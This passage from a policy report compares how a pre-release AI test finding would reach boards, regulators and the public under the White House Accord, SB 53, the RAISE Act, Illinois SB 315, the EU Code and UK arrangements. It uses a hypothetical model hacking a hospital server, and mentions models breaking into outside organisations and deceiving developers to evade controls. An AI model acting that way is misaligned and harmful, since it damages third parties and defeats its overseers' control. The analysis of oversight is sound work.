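The auditor therefore reports to directors. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg described the same arrangement, in which boards would independently review the auditors' reports. This is better than the one-line summary in the earlier hospital example, because management would not write everything the committee reads.

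But an auditor of controls does a different job from a tester of models. The auditor might confirm that the company runs a hacking test before every release and that somebody signs off the result, without learning that the model broke into the hospital server in 3 of 20 attempts. If UK AISI found that flaw, the finding would go to the developer's safety staff, and the committee would learn of it only if those staff or the auditor included it in a report. The word "evaluator" allows a company to appoint an organisation like METR, whose report would then go to the committee, but nothing in the reported terms requires the company to do so.

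It is also uncertain which committees qualify. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the most relevant experience, but it belongs to the nonprofit's board rather than the company's. At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so even directors with no other tie to the company owe their seats to him.

#### The deadlines

The Accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the same six companies, except that it lists SpaceX instead of xAI. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027,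 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

An auditor who signs a contract on 31 December has a month before the committee meets, and may have no standards to audit against until the day of the meeting. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The directors will probably spend their first meeting hearing from management, which they could already do before the Accord.

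A company that misses a date faces no penalty. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. The reported terms do not require a company to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government.

### Who may audit

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, made the most detailed criticism of the Accord's auditing layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. The other might agree a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks, and customers could still mistake the favourable report for an endorsement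 of the whole system.

Schellman sells AI assurance, so Desai has a commercial interest in rules that favour accredited firms. That is a reason for caution about Desai's proposed solution, which includes minimum qualifications and, in some cases, accreditation. There is little reason to doubt the problem Desai identifies, since anyone can see that the reported terms contain no such definitions. Desai also concedes that assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence but do not automatically understand how a model behaves under attack.

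The companies could adopt existing standards. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the startup AIUC released one in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives from large firms. An accountants' body has since combined AIUC's certification with its own examinations in a service that includes quarterly retesting. The Accord leaves the choice to the signatories, who agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies will help write the standards for their own audits.

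The word "hire" raises a smaller problem. METR, which has perhaps the longest record of publicly criticising developers' safety arguments, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, so it could serve only as an unpaid auditor. A company that wanted an easy audit could pay one of many other auditors instead.

#### The case for a voluntary pledge

Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. At the same event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Zuckerberg argued more modestly that the Accord was a start and something the whole industry could agree to. According to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*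 reported that the administration was considering doing so.

Speed is the best argument for the pledge. If the companies keep to the timetable, they will have auditors three months after signing, whereas the Illinois law doesn't require any until 2028. A voluntary pledge also lets companies try a kind of audit that nobody yet knows how to do well, before a legislature writes the wrong version into law.

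The case is weaker on compliance. Deutscher points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that such safeguards do not always work. A company that already has an internal safety team gives up nothing by promising to form one. The auditor and the committee would be real changes at some companies, but they are also the promises a company could most easily keep in name only. Two weeks before the signing, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations article *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments were only a start and that safety would need enforceable standards and independent oversight. The article discusses earlier pledges, not the Accord, but the Accord provided neither enforceable standards nor independent oversight.

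The Accord deals with audits inside companies and does not make the government's own testing public. On 9 September a group of advocates had asked Trump, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to release the framework under which federal agencies review frontier models. The Accord does not address that request. An outsider may learn that a company has an auditor and that the government has tested its model, but not what either found.

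### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been binding law since January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

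Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to judge whether its protections work. A company that used hardly any third parties could apparently comply by saying so.

When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". This clause comes closest to requiring disclosure of outside test results. The company must disclose that METR, for example, took part, but it does not have to attach METR's report or quote its conclusion. If METR's work formed part of the company's own assessment, the summary of results should reflect it, but the company writes the summary.

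A developer may cut passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each cut and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This description resembles the statement on redactions in the August 2026 report on OpenAI's agents, but the law requires it, and it covers only the developer's own documents.

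State officials receive two kinds of report. Developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office can share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office is to publish anonymised annual summaries.

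SB 53 requires a large developer to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers and breaches of the law, and to share their reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing doesn't get that report. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board on staff complaints fit this rule. Under the law, an alarming test result therefore has a firmer route to the board if an employee reports it through this channel than if staff file it normally. Outside evaluators are not employees, so METR's staff could not use the channel.

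Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but a lawsuit would also attract attention and could make documents public. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely told the public it had met the Accord's auditing commitment might therefore break California law, even though breaking the Accord carries no penalty.

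### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers above the same revenue threshold as California's. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state is setting up an office for this in its Department of Financial Services. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

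A company with 15 days to report an incident can investigate, take legal advice and prepare a polished report that its directors have had a chance to influence. If the deadline is 72 hours, the company will probably have to tell the state what it knows so far, and officials may learn of the incident before most of the board does. The New York law does not seem to have an equivalent of California's quarterly reports to directors.

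Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any state. Unlike the Accord's audits, these are required by law.

An annual audit is still a poor way to catch a particular finding before a release. Leading developers release new models every few months, so an auditor who arrived in spring might read about the hospital test long after the model went on sale. Audits are better at finding patterns. An auditor with a year of test reports could notice that outside testers had raised the same weakness four times and that management had called it minor each time. That depends on whether the auditor may read the testers' original reports, including any that a government institute supplied in confidence.

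### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the chapter relevant to this report, and Meta refused to sign.

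Under that chapter, a developer writes a Model Report on each such model, explaining the model's risks and why the company considers them acceptable. It gives the report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, by the time the model goes on the market. In some cases it can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report at once. The AI Office gets the text without redactions, unless national security laws require them.

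The Model Report must contain any available reports from the independent external evaluators who tested the model. This lets the AI Office compare the evaluators' reports with the developer's account of them, which readers of a California summary can't do. The developer does not have to endorse the evaluators' findings. If it used no external evaluator, it must explain why, and the Code allows only two reasons: the model is similar to, or safer than, a model already shown to be safe enough, or the developer searched properly and found nobody qualified.

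The Code gives the AI Office a fairly strong claim to private evaluators' reports but a much weaker one to those of other governments, because developers hand over evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. OpenAI's published contract terms would seldom prevent this, since they leave OpenAI free to share the findings. But if UK AISI had given a developer its findings on condition that it not share them, the developer could leave them out of the Model Report without breaching the Code. A classified American finding would almost certainly be left out too.

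Under the Code, a developer should also assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, for example to the board's risk or audit committee or another independent body. That body should receive assurance that the company's risk processes are adequate. As with the Accord, this assurance concerns processes rather than test scores. The Code does not entitle directors to the evaluators' reports that go to the regulator, so they might read only a summary of a METR report that a European official can read in full.

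Signatories give the public less information than they give the regulator. They publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. A signatory that ignores the Code does not automatically breach the Act, but it loses the easiest way to prove that it complied.

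### The British debate about a statute

Britain has perhaps the most experienced government testers, but no law requires developers to give them anything. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians supported a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI for binding rules, and the government replied that existing rules already regulated AI.

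The government's reply is true of many uses of AI. The medicines regulator, for example, can examine software that diagnoses patients. But the issue here is access to unreleased general-purpose models, which the regulator has no obvious power to demand.

Supporters of the voluntary system can point to the close cooperation UK AISI already gets. A developer that resented a British law could also release its models later in Britain than elsewhere. Supporters of a statute can cite the American request, reported in 2026, that developers withhold new models from UK AISI. If British law had required the test, a company would have had to choose between following Washington's request and keeping its right to sell in the United Kingdom.

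A bill could require companies to submit models for testing and still leave the results with the same safety team as before. British financial law offers a useful precedent, because a regulator can require a bank to commission a report from an outside expert, and the report goes to the regulator whatever the bank's managers think of it. An AI bill could also name the developer's board as a recipient, which would take one sentence and be more valuable than many of the longer provisions on testing methods.

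### One finding under each regime

The table returns to the hospital test, with the finding arriving ten days before release. It assumes that the developer is large, has signed both the Accord and the EU Code, and sells the model in all these places, and that New York's law is already in force.

| Regime | Who must hear of the finding | By when | Do directors hear? | Does the public hear? | If the company stays silent |
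|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The board committee, if an auditor or controls team includes it in a report | No date | Yes, in that case | No | No penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody by name; the release report may have to summarise it | At release | Only if an employee complains | Perhaps, in summary | Up to $1 million, if a summary was due |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably nobody by name, as in California | At release, if at all | No rule found | Perhaps, in summary | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
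| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, including the tester's report if confidentiality allows | At release, or up to 15 business days later | Not necessarily | Perhaps, in summary | Possible fine under the AI Act |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | None | No rule | No | No penalty |

Illinois would probably treat the finding much as California does until 2028, when an auditor might also come across it.

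The finding does not count as a critical safety incident in California, because nobody has been hurt and the model did what the tester asked, so the state's emergency office would not receive an incident report. The company has to mention the finding in its public report only if it thinks that three break-ins bear on a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it could argue in good faith that they don't.

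Suppose the model gets out of the test and breaks into a real hospital's server, as models from several developers did to outside organisations in 2026, but no patient is harmed. California's definition may still not cover the incident, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The incident would otherwise count only if the model deceived its developer to get around the company's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU Code calls for a report to the AI Office within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the Act regulates models on the European market, so a company could dispute whether an attack by an unreleased model on an American hospital counts.

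None of these laws or pledges requires anyone to warn the company that makes the server, though a responsible developer would do so voluntarily.
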